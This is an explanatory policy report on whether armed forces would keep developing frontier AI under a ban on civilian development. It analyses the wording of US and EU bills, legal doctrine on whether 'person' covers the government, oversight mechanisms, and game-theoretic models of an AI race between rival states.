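# Would military AI development continue under a ban on civilian frontier AI?

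## What the claim says and what it assumes

Campaigners and some legislators want to ban or pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A common objection is that a ban would stop companies but not armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would continue openly if the law exempted them and secretly if it did not. On this view, the technology would still be developed, and the public would know less about it than it does now.

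Developers make a frontier model from data in a long computation called a training run. Leading runs have lasted more than 100 days and used tens of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A run also needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. The run produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run and modify the model.

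Which models count as frontier changes over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines them mainly as the models with the largest training runs so far, and put the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in mid-2025. A ban would have to set a fixed threshold or give someone the power to change it.

Companies build nearly all of these models. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities jointly produced five, a university produced one, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. No armed force appears among the organisations in Stanford HAI's chart. The count rests on a hand-picked list that would miss a secret model, so it is good evidence only about the publicly visible frontier.

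Compute follows the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most compute. All five are American companies, though Epoch AI says it knows the American industry better than others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's 2023 point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI.

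### Three versions of the claim

"The military would carry on" can be a prediction about a legal exemption, about lawbreaking at home or about a foreign state.

A ban can leave out the armed forces, either through an explicit clause or by not mentioning them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, because a national-security exemption would push AI work out of the civilian sector and into the military one. The military work would then be legal and could be done openly. Judging this version of the claim therefore requires looking first at the wording of the bill, and then at whether defence budgets would pay for the work. For example, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying the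 systems it covers, according to the critical account in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Lawyers would have to determine whether "person" includes the Army.

In another version of the claim, the law covers the military but an agency breaks it. The wording of the bill then matters much less, apart from its penalties and inspection rules. Judging this version requires knowing how agencies behaved under earlier prohibitions, and whether anyone could hide a computation of this size from their overseers.

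A foreign state may not need to break a ban to continue developing military AI. An American statute does not bind the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, nor would a Chinese one bind the Pentagon. A treaty would bind only the states that join it. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, notes that a government could refuse to sign a treaty, or sign and covertly continue. For a state that refuses to sign, the relevant evidence is its aims, its chips and its own rules on AI. For a state that signs and cheats, the evidence also includes what foreign inspectors and intelligence services could find.

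Evidence for one version of the claim is not evidence for another. Proof that the PLA would train frontier models under an American ban would not show that the Pentagon would break American law. Likewise, even a tightly drafted American statute with no military exemption would not be evidence of what Beijing would do. The versions do affect each other in practice, because legislators who expect a rival to continue have a reason to exempt their own military.

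### Using a model and developing one

Military use means running or adapting an existing model for defence work, while military development means training a new frontier model. The two need separate treatment because a ban could stop one without stopping the other. Almost all publicly visible military work with frontier AI is use, not development.

GenAI.mil is an example of the military using AI models that companies trained. The Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 to give its 3 million staff secure access to generative AI, and it runs on models from companies including Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Chatham House. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

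A national project of the kind that *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines would be military development in the full sense if it trained its own models for the armed forces. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) The paper notes that the private sector is developing powerful AI with very little government oversight. It suggests that the US government may seek more control as it becomes more aware of what the technology means for national security.

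Some cases are hard to classify as development or use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy "military-tuned" frontier models. Tuning changes a model's behaviour through further training, usually with far less compute than the original run. This report counts tuning as use because the expensive training has already happened. A ban would still need a limit on how much further training is allowed before a model counts as new, or a determined agency could do extensive development and call it tuning.

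Several proposals deliberately distinguish between using AI and developing it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and verify one another's compliance. Running existing AI systems would stay legal, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. The paper warns that if someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor its use too, even on small clusters of chips, and that containing it might be prohibitively difficult. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, similarly says in its *FAQ* that it wants to prohibit more powerful general models and leave almost all existing AI legal. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further, since its ban on possessing and deploying covered systems could also restrict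 use.

Military use would almost certainly continue under the kind of ban PauseAI wants. GenAI.mil could keep running its current models. Armies without contracts for such models could download weights, since publishing weights without restrictions was the second most common form of release among the notable models of 2025. Critics who predict continued use are right, but this is not an objection to the ban, which was never meant to stop it.

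The harder claim is about development, where the word "continue" is a little misleading. If companies do nearly all the frontier training today, an armed force would mostly have to start such work or take it over. The number of people using GenAI.mil is decent evidence that the Pentagon wants AI, but not that it could train a frontier model itself. It may instead be a sign that the Pentagon depends on suppliers.

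### Four conditions that all have to hold

For a particular state to go on developing frontier AI for military purposes under a ban, four things have to be true:

1. The text of the ban lets the state continue, or the state is willing to break it.
2. The state wants to continue.
3. The state is able to, with the chips, electricity, staff and data it could get.
4. Nobody finds the programme and stops it.

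The last condition fails only if someone both finds the programme and stops it. If inspectors discover a secret data centre but can do nothing about it, the work can continue.

All four conditions must hold together, which is generally less likely than any one of them holding. If each has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Someone could therefore think each condition likely and still have to conclude that the four together are less likely than not. At 0.9 each the product is about 0.66, and at 0.7 it is about 0.24. A single unlikely condition lowers the result sharply. With three conditions at 0.9 and one at 0.2, it is about 0.15. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the actual probabilities.

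But the conditions are not independent, which matters more than whether each has a probability of 0.7 or 0.8. A government that fears a rival is more likely to write an exemption, want the model and pay for it. Suppose the world is equally likely to be tense or calm. In the tense world all four conditions are certain to hold, and in the calm one each has an independent probability of 0.6. Each condition still averages 0.8, but the probability that all four hold is now about 0.56. If we know only that each condition has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all four hold can be anywhere from 0.2, if no two ever fail together, to 0.8, if they always fail together.

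Multiplying the probabilities correctly means estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. For example, one would estimate how likely a state is to be able to train a frontier model given that it badly wants to, and how likely it is to escape detection given that it has gathered enough chips. The chance of escaping detection can go up or down. More chips make a programme more capable but harder to hide, while better chips may help with both capability and concealment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre with better chips needs less electricity for the same work and is therefore easier to conceal.

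A clear military exemption satisfies two of the four conditions, because the work is legal and enforcers have no grounds to stop it. Only motive and ability remain in question. If each has a probability of 0.8, the chance that military development continues is 0.64, compared with 0.41 when all four conditions are uncertain. This is why the wording of a ban deserves attention first.

The number of states, however, makes the claim more likely to be true. "Some military somewhere would carry on" is much easier to defend than "the American military would carry on". If three states each had an independent probability of 0.41 of continuing, the chance that at least one would continue would be about 0.79. But this applies only to states that could plausibly train a frontier model. Governments that want one but can't get the chips add almost nothing to the probability.

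### Who makes the argument

Opponents of a pause make this claim most often. In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, responded to Anthropic's suggestion that the world should have the option to slow AI development. Its article, *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, repeats the group's earlier argument that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that each has a strong incentive to defect. The group also doubts that detecting violations would help much, because complying governments could not enforce the agreement against a sufficiently powerful state. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, emphasizes mistrust more. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that "militaries that fear surprise" will not hold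 back when they cannot confirm that a rival is holding back too.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues against a proposed ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks. In Marketing AI Institute's summary of the argument, enforcing the ban would require an official institution to build superintelligence, which would give it to governments that already have armies and police. This is close to the exemption version on a world scale, and it assumes that somebody would have to build superintelligence.

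People who want a pause or a ban worry about parts of this too. PauseAI (2024) conceded in its proposal that countries will not give up a competitive advantage for long if others keep training, and concluded that the pause has to be global. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, opposes a unilateral American ban on data centres, partly because China is investing heavily in AI for warfare. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one participant feared that AI companies would use their insider position to get exceptions for safety research written into a treaty. An army could use such exceptions too.

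The two camps share much of the premise. The Internet Governance Project sees the incentive to defect as a reason to give up on a pause, while PauseAI sees it as a reason to call for a treaty that China signs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, dispute the premise. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they write that their treaty would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, and that cutting-edge AI still needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips. Their main reply, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, is that a leader who believed superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, would have no reason to race for it. This reply depends on how strongly leaders hold that belief, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a government that saw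 a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe might well go ahead. For that case they want monitoring and strict enforcement, up to military force against a state that will not stop.

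## Whether the text of a ban reaches the military

Legislators can leave the armed forces out of a rule in at least five ways. They can exempt the armed forces expressly, regulate only products on the market, let an official waive the rule, put permissions in a classified annex, or not mention the armed forces at all. Silence is much harder to judge than an express exemption, which is easy to find and criticise, and most of the difficulty in interpreting the American bills comes from silence.

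### Exemptions, market rules, waivers and annexes

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 expressly exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, "regardless of the type of entity" doing it, so it applies to private contractors as well as defence ministries. Under the Act's recitals, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes is not exempt, nor is a military system later used for policing.

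If a ban copied this clause, a company could not exempt a civilian model by finding one military customer, but it could train a new model for the military alone. Bostrom worries about this shift from civilian to military work.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely, so the convention places no duties on armies. Governments also need not apply it to national security work, including that of intelligence agencies, on the loosely worded understanding that such work still respects international law and their own democratic institutions.

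Neither exemption is much evidence of what a national parliament would write. The Council of Europe's founding statute keeps defence out of its remit, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The negotiators therefore had little power to regulate armies, whereas Congress can regulate the US military.

A rule can also miss the military because it applies only when a product reaches the market. The EU Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system is sold or put into service. In the United States, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would bar anyone from deploying "in interstate or foreign commerce" a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they complied with a federal testing programme, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. An army that trained a model and kept it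 on its own classified network could argue that it had deployed nothing in commerce, though a contractor that sold the model to the army would have a weaker argument.

Waivers work differently, because the rule covers the military until someone suspends it. The main US law on hazardous waste explicitly applies to federal agencies, but it lets the President exempt a facility for a year at a time in the country's "paramount interest". In the 1990s, former workers sued over the alleged burning of toxic waste at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51. President Clinton responded in 1995 by exempting the base from any requirement to disclose classified information under the waste laws. A frontier AI ban with a similar waiver would look strict, but a president could exempt the military from it. A waiver is still better than a ban that doesn't mention the military,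 since a named person has to sign it and, under the waste law, the President has to report it to Congress.

A classified annex leaves much less of a public record. Congress uses annexes to set out secret budgets, but they can also contain exceptions. In 2003, Congress ended Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project, but a classified annex let parts of the work continue. Someone who read only the public text of a ban could not rule out such an exception.

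### The data centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The bill would halt all construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters, and expressly ended the moratorium.

A site qualifies as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also qualifies if it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and is equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid. A military site below 20 megawatts could therefore still qualify because of how it is used.

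The bill has no defence exception. It forbids construction without specifying who may not build, so its plain wording covers a new Pentagon data centre.

Some of the other provisions fit a Pentagon site badly, though. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including its financing, energy use, water use and noise. Each report would include a certification that the site had used no federal, state or local subsidies. A data centre that the Army pays for could hardly certify this. A government lawyer could argue that Congress was only thinking of commercial sites, especially since the bill's findings are almost entirely about technology companies and the people who run them. This argument isn't absurd, but to accept it, a court would have to add an exception that the text doesn't contain.

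The bill's enforcement provisions look weaker than its coverage. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill has no penalty clause. The Energy Department would also have to police itself as well as the Pentagon, because it runs the American nuclear weapons design laboratories, which have some of the government's largest supercomputers.

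More importantly, S. 4214 freezes construction but not training, so it would limit how far a military programme could grow without forbidding one. The armed forces could lease or take over existing data centres and do as much training there as the hardware allowed. Even a fairly small site would be useful. Twenty megawatts can power very roughly 14,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks.

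### The superintelligence ban

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 is closer to a true civilian ban because it covers development. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill faces "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

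Reason reports that the bill's ban on systems with dangerous "precursor" traits covers internal as well as external deployment, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping such a system in-house rather than selling it. Reason also reports that reckless violations would be crimes, as would intentional ones. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons among these traits, and a weapons laboratory might want that ability.

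It is unsettled whether such a ban would bind the Pentagon. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a rule that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. It mentions no defence exemption, but it also doesn't mention federal agencies, the armed forces or contractors, so it doesn't establish that the ban covers them. That depends on how the bill defines its terms and, if it leaves them undefined, on how courts interpret them.

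Much of the sponsors' description is about companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the ban as a way of holding "frontier labs to their words". According to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI after the pause would need a charter from the new department. Roll Call reports that firms would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. It is unclear how an army would fit into this system. If it needs a charter, it may have no way to get one, since it isn't a company, but if it doesn't need one, it could end up with more freedom than any firm.

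### What "person" and "entity" mean

American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, unless the statute's text or context shows that Congress meant otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* in 2019. The Postal Service wanted to challenge a patent owned by Return Mail through a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a federal agency was not a person for this purpose. It relied partly on Congress's default definition of "person", which lists individuals, companies and various associations but not the government.

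*Return Mail* was about who could use a procedure, though, not who had to obey a prohibition such as a ban. An older case, *Nardone v. United States* (1937), is more favourable to the ban's supporters. Federal agents had tapped the telephones of suspected alcohol smugglers, although a statute provided that "no person" could intercept and divulge such messages without permission. The Court held that the statute covered federal agents. It said the presumption protects the government mainly where a law would take away an established power of the state, or where applying the law to officials would be absurd, as with a speed limit for fire engines.

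Lawyers for the Pentagon would reply that developing weapons is clearly an established power of the state. They could also point out that in 1940 President Roosevelt authorised wiretaps in national defence cases despite the Court's ruling, reasoning that the Court had not meant it to apply to them.

The word "entity" in a ban may help it reach the military. The US Bankruptcy Code defines "entity" to include governmental units, but generally excludes them from its definition of "person". Courts also try to read statutes so that no word is redundant. "Person" normally covers companies already, so if a ban applies to any "person or entity", "entity" should cover something more, and government bodies are an obvious candidate.

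But the penalties in the sponsors' summary suggest that the ban would not cover the military. Persons would face up to 20 years in prison, and entities would face the "corporate death penalty". Here "person" seems to mean a human being, and "entity" seems to mean a company, since a corporate death penalty could not apply to a government body like the Army.

The best argument that the bill covers the military is its purpose. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and US policy would be to prevent its development "anywhere in the world". It would be strange for Congress to demand this of every other country while allowing the Pentagon to build one without saying so. Many judges would find that persuasive, but others would want the operative text to cover the military. If the bill's definitions were as vague as the summary, a Pentagon lawyer who wanted development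 to continue could probably find a credible legal argument for it.

### Contractors

The presumption about "person" protects the government but not the companies that work for it, and companies do nearly all frontier training.

*Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) shows the difference between the military's immunity and that of its contractors. The Navy had hired a marketing firm to send recruiting texts, and a recipient sued the firm under a law against unsolicited automated messages. Nobody disputed that the Navy was immune, but the Supreme Court held that the firm did not share the Navy's complete immunity, so the lawsuit could continue.

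The Navy had told the firm to text only people who had agreed to receive messages, but the firm allegedly ignored this. Contractors have a better defence when they follow government orders that the government had the authority to give. If the Pentagon ordered a company to train a banned model, the company would argue that it was only carrying out lawful instructions. Its opponents would reply that no official can authorise what Congress has forbidden. A court would then have to decide from the wording of the ban whether Congress had forbidden the training.

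So a ban that says only "person" would probably cover OpenAI or Google when they train a model for the Pentagon, but might not cover government employees doing the same work. The EU exemption, by contrast, applies to contractors as well as ministries. Banning contractors from this work would seriously hinder military development.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a comparison

The sponsors compare their proposed prison terms to the existing penalties for "unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The word "unlawfully" is needed because some nuclear weapons development is lawful. Congress can forbid a technology to almost everyone while reserving it for the government, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

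Section 92 makes it a crime for any person to develop, make, possess or use an atomic weapon, except as section 91 provides. Section 91 authorises the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work now belongs to the Energy Department, to research and produce such weapons. This work requires the President's express consent and direction at least once a year. The President can also authorise the Defense Department to make or acquire weapons.

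The Act's definition of "person" is its most useful part for anyone drafting an AI ban. Congress expressly included any "Government agency other than the Commission" rather than leaving the question to a presumption. The Army is therefore a person under the Act and cannot build a bomb on its own initiative.

Private persons could not make nuclear weapons, but the US government held more than 30,000 of them in the 1960s. This is close to what critics of an AI ban predict. But it happened because Congress explicitly authorised it, so it is not evidence that a ban covering both private and military development would lead to military development.

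An AI ban could use the Act's definition and leave out the authorisation. Congress would have to define "person" to include every federal department and agency, along with contractors acting on their behalf. This would take about a sentence, and Congress has added similar wording to an existing law before. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal agencies did not have to pay certain punitive fines under environmental law. Congress amended the hazardous waste law the same year to state that "person" includes each federal department, agency and instrumentality.

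It is harder to tell whether Congress would want to include a sentence applying the ban to the military. A sponsor who proposes one is openly asking the armed forces to give something up, and will lose votes over it. A bill that is vague about the military is easier to support, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the vagueness.

### Bills that do name the Pentagon

Other bills from 2026 show that senators can write rules for military AI, but these bills mostly regulate how the military uses it. None of the bills described here would stop the Pentagon from training a frontier model.

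Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. The bill would require a senior official to approve in writing any high-consequence AI application, such as one that supports lethal targeting or cyber operations, before the Pentagon deployed it. The Secretary of Defense would have to notify the Armed Services Committees of both houses 15 days before a new category of such applications went into operation. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards.

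These duties begin with "operational deployment", which the bill defines to exclude testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment, so a secret training run would not trigger the notice. Elsewhere, the bill does cover some development. Its definition of a covered contract includes developing and training models for the Pentagon, and it counts certain unexpected model behaviour, including automated research toward more powerful AI, as a "covered incident". But the Secretary designates which models count as frontier models, so the department would help decide how much of its own work is supervised.

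Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, followed on 8 June. It defines a covered AI capability as one designed, developed, bought or used "by, on behalf of, or shared with the Department". In a ban, this wording would deal with both the agency problem and the contractor problem. With some exceptions, the bill would also require three senior officials to review an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon before formal development began. This requirement covers weapon systems that use AI to choose targets or recommend the use of force, so a general-purpose model would not need such a review until someone built it into one.

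The Senate referred both bills to its Armed Services Committee on introduction. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed also planned a Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act, on how the Pentagon acquires and tests AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. S. 4214, by contrast, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Referrals follow a bill's subject and don't settle what it covers, but they affect who examines it, so the senators who know most about secret military programmes may never look closely at a ban written as commercial regulation.

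### Making the executive obey in secret

If Congress passed a ban that plainly covered the Pentagon, most of the people enforcing it would work for the same president as the people who might break it. Congress has several ways to deal with this conflict of interest, but secrecy weakens all of them to different degrees.

Criminal penalties depend on the Justice Department choosing to prosecute, and the President can pardon federal crimes. Officials can also ask the department's Office of Legal Counsel for an opinion that their programme is lawful, and prosecutors are very unlikely to charge people who relied on one in good faith. Classified evidence can also block a prosecution, because defendants may need secret documents to defend themselves. In 1989 a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged over the Iran–Contra affair, after the Attorney General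 refused to let the court disclose classified information. Prison terms may deter contractors' staff more effectively, because an engineer facing 20 years would have to trust that the legal opinion would still protect them under the next president.

A ban on spending avoids the argument about "person", because agencies can only spend what Congress gives them. Officials who spend money without authority can face prison under the Antideficiency Act, although apparently no one has ever been prosecuted under it. Officials could still evade the ban by describing a training run as tuning or testing, and only a few people in Congress would see the classified accounts. They could also seek money from outside the government. After Congress barred intelligence agencies from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in 1984, White House staff used money from foreign donors and profits from secret arms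 sales to Iran. Funding a frontier training run this way would be much harder, because it costs so much more than arming a rebel group.

Congress can also require reports, as it does each year for the Pentagon's special access programmes, which are classified programmes with extra limits on who may know about them. For the most sensitive ones, the Secretary of Defense can waive the normal report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Those few legislators may have no technical staff with clearance, and they can't easily tell their colleagues what they learned. Reporting also works only if the agency reports honestly, and an agency that is already breaking the law may not.

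Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have clearances and can demand documents. But the Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating matters that involve intelligence or sensitive operational plans, if the Secretary judges this necessary for national security. Congress must be notified within 30 days, which could alert it to a problem. The President can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

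Whistleblowers might be the best source of information, because a frontier programme needs many skilled people and some of them would object. The law lets intelligence employees and contractors take complaints to Congress through an inspector general, but it gives them no general right to tell the press, and the Espionage Act has no public interest defence. Complaints made through the official route can also be delayed. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after the Office of Legal Counsel advised that it did not qualify as an "urgent concern". It reached Congress within weeks, but only after the dispute had become public. An AI ban could rule out that argument by defining a prohibited training run as an urgent concern.

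Courts can stop a president who acts openly. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure in less than two months. The mill owners could sue because they knew what the government had done. If a programme is secret, there may be no one who knows enough to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared secret surveillance, because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Even plaintiffs with direct knowledge can lose, since the government can withhold evidence as a state secret. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Groom Lake workers' case on those grounds, although they had been at the base themselves.

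## Why a state would keep developing AI under a ban

Gaps in a ban matter only if someone in government wants to train a frontier model anyway. The usual motive is fear of a rival, which international relations scholars studied long before AI.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe (*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, 1978). Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Even if two governments are not aggressive, neither can be sure what the other's future leaders will do with their ships, so each builds more of its own.

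A model that finds security holes in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often functionally identical. A government that watches a rival build a data centre therefore has trouble telling whether it is for civilian or military use.

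### Two games with the same players

Suppose two rival states have agreed to stop developing frontier AI, and each must decide whether to comply. The following payoffs are invented. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one continues, it gains 3 from its lead and the other loses 4. If both continue, each loses 1 from the race. Any development also imposes an expected harm on both states, because the developers might lose control of the system. The table gives one state's payoffs when its leaders put that harm at 1 and when they put it at 4. The rival's payoffs mirror them.

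| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if expected harm is 1 | Payoff if expected harm is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | Stop | 2 | −1 |
| Stop | Continue | −5 | −8 |
| Continue | Continue | −2 | −5 |

When the harm is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by continuing, whether its rival stops (2 instead of 0) or continues (−2 instead of −5). Both therefore continue and get −2, although each would get 0 if both stopped. Promises to stop don't help, because each state does better by breaking them.

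When the harm is 4, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together only if none runs off after a rabbit. A state now does better to stop if its rival stops (0 against −1), but still does better to continue if its rival continues (−5 against −8), so each would stop if it were sure the other would. The game changes once the expected harm exceeds the 3 points a state could gain by being the only one ahead, so fear of losing control of AI can cause this change even if relations between the rivals stay the same.

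A stag hunt can still end in a race, because each state needs to be confident enough that the other will stop. With a harm of 4, stopping is the better choice only if the rival is more than 75 per cent likely to stop.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are much more optimistic. They argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that verification "could be far from perfect" and still allow cooperation. In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to cooperate.

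The gap between 11 and 75 per cent comes largely from different assumptions about how bad it is to be cheated. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, the cheated state is only slightly worse off than in an open race. This is hard to reconcile with an assumption they borrow from advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They could reply that an open race is nearly as bad as losing one, because it risks war, loss of control and the end of democratic government at home. The 11 per cent figure is reasonable if leaders accept that, but not if they think they could win the race safely.

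Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had a large enough safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, and in 1950 President Truman sided with them. A state with a wide margin can wait to see whether its rival cheats, but leaders who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly and be decisive will feel they have no margin.

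### How much fear it takes

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the switch between the two games for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each develop AGI at either a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of coming first, which is below one half. If anyone accelerates, both countries suffer a harm c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

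(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt when the inequality is reversed. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while the other does not. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the switch comes at a harm of 2. The model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI, so it is really about speed, and applies to a ban only by analogy.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. Its formulas imply that two equally capable rivals, in a winner-takes-all contest with little doubt about the technology, would both race if they considered catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they would be in a stag hunt, in which each stops only if it expects the other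 to stop. Above 8.9, each would stop even if the other continued.

The case for both states stopping depends on leaders believing something like the 15 per cent, even though human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which the leading state pauses and the one behind races, because it sees a chance to overtake. This is a problem for any plan that relies on the leading state setting an example.

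The paper's evidence that fear is rising consists mostly of open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This is little indication of whether the officials who would approve a secret programme are more afraid. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though this doesn't affect the algebra.

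None of these models can establish which game the United States and China are in. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argued that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The models are still useful for showing which beliefs matter.

### A rule for deciding whether to cheat

Katzke and Futerman show how a state's decision to build superintelligence can depend on its estimate of what a rival will do. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, so it goes ahead. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 per cent, the same reasoning would lead it to stop.

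A fuller rule has to include the risk of getting caught. A government that cares only about its own interests should continue in secret if

G + rL > pF + H + K

where:

- G is the expected gain from having a better model than the ban allows;
- r is the probability that the rival is cheating, and L is the loss that the government's own programme would prevent in that case;
- p is the probability of detection, which depends largely on how visible the chips and power supply are, and F is the penalty, such as sanctions or sabotage of the data centre;
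- H is the expected harm from the government's own system;
- K is the cost of the programme.

The next table applies the rule to two governments, again with invented numbers. The governments differ only in how likely they think the rival is to be cheating.

| Term | Suspicious government | Trusting government |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a better model (G) | 20 | 20 |
| Loss avoided if the rival cheats (rL) | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
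| **Total for continuing** | **70** | **40** |
| Expected penalty (pF) | 0.4 × 75 = 30 | 0.4 × 75 = 30 |
| Harm from its own system (H) | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 |
| Cost (K) | 10 | 10 |
| **Total against continuing** | **60** | **60** |
| **Decision** | **Continue** | **Stop** |

The decision changes when r reaches 0.4, but other beliefs can change it too. If the suspicious government thought the chance of a disaster with its own system was 10 per cent instead of 5, the total against continuing would rise to 80 and the government would stop.

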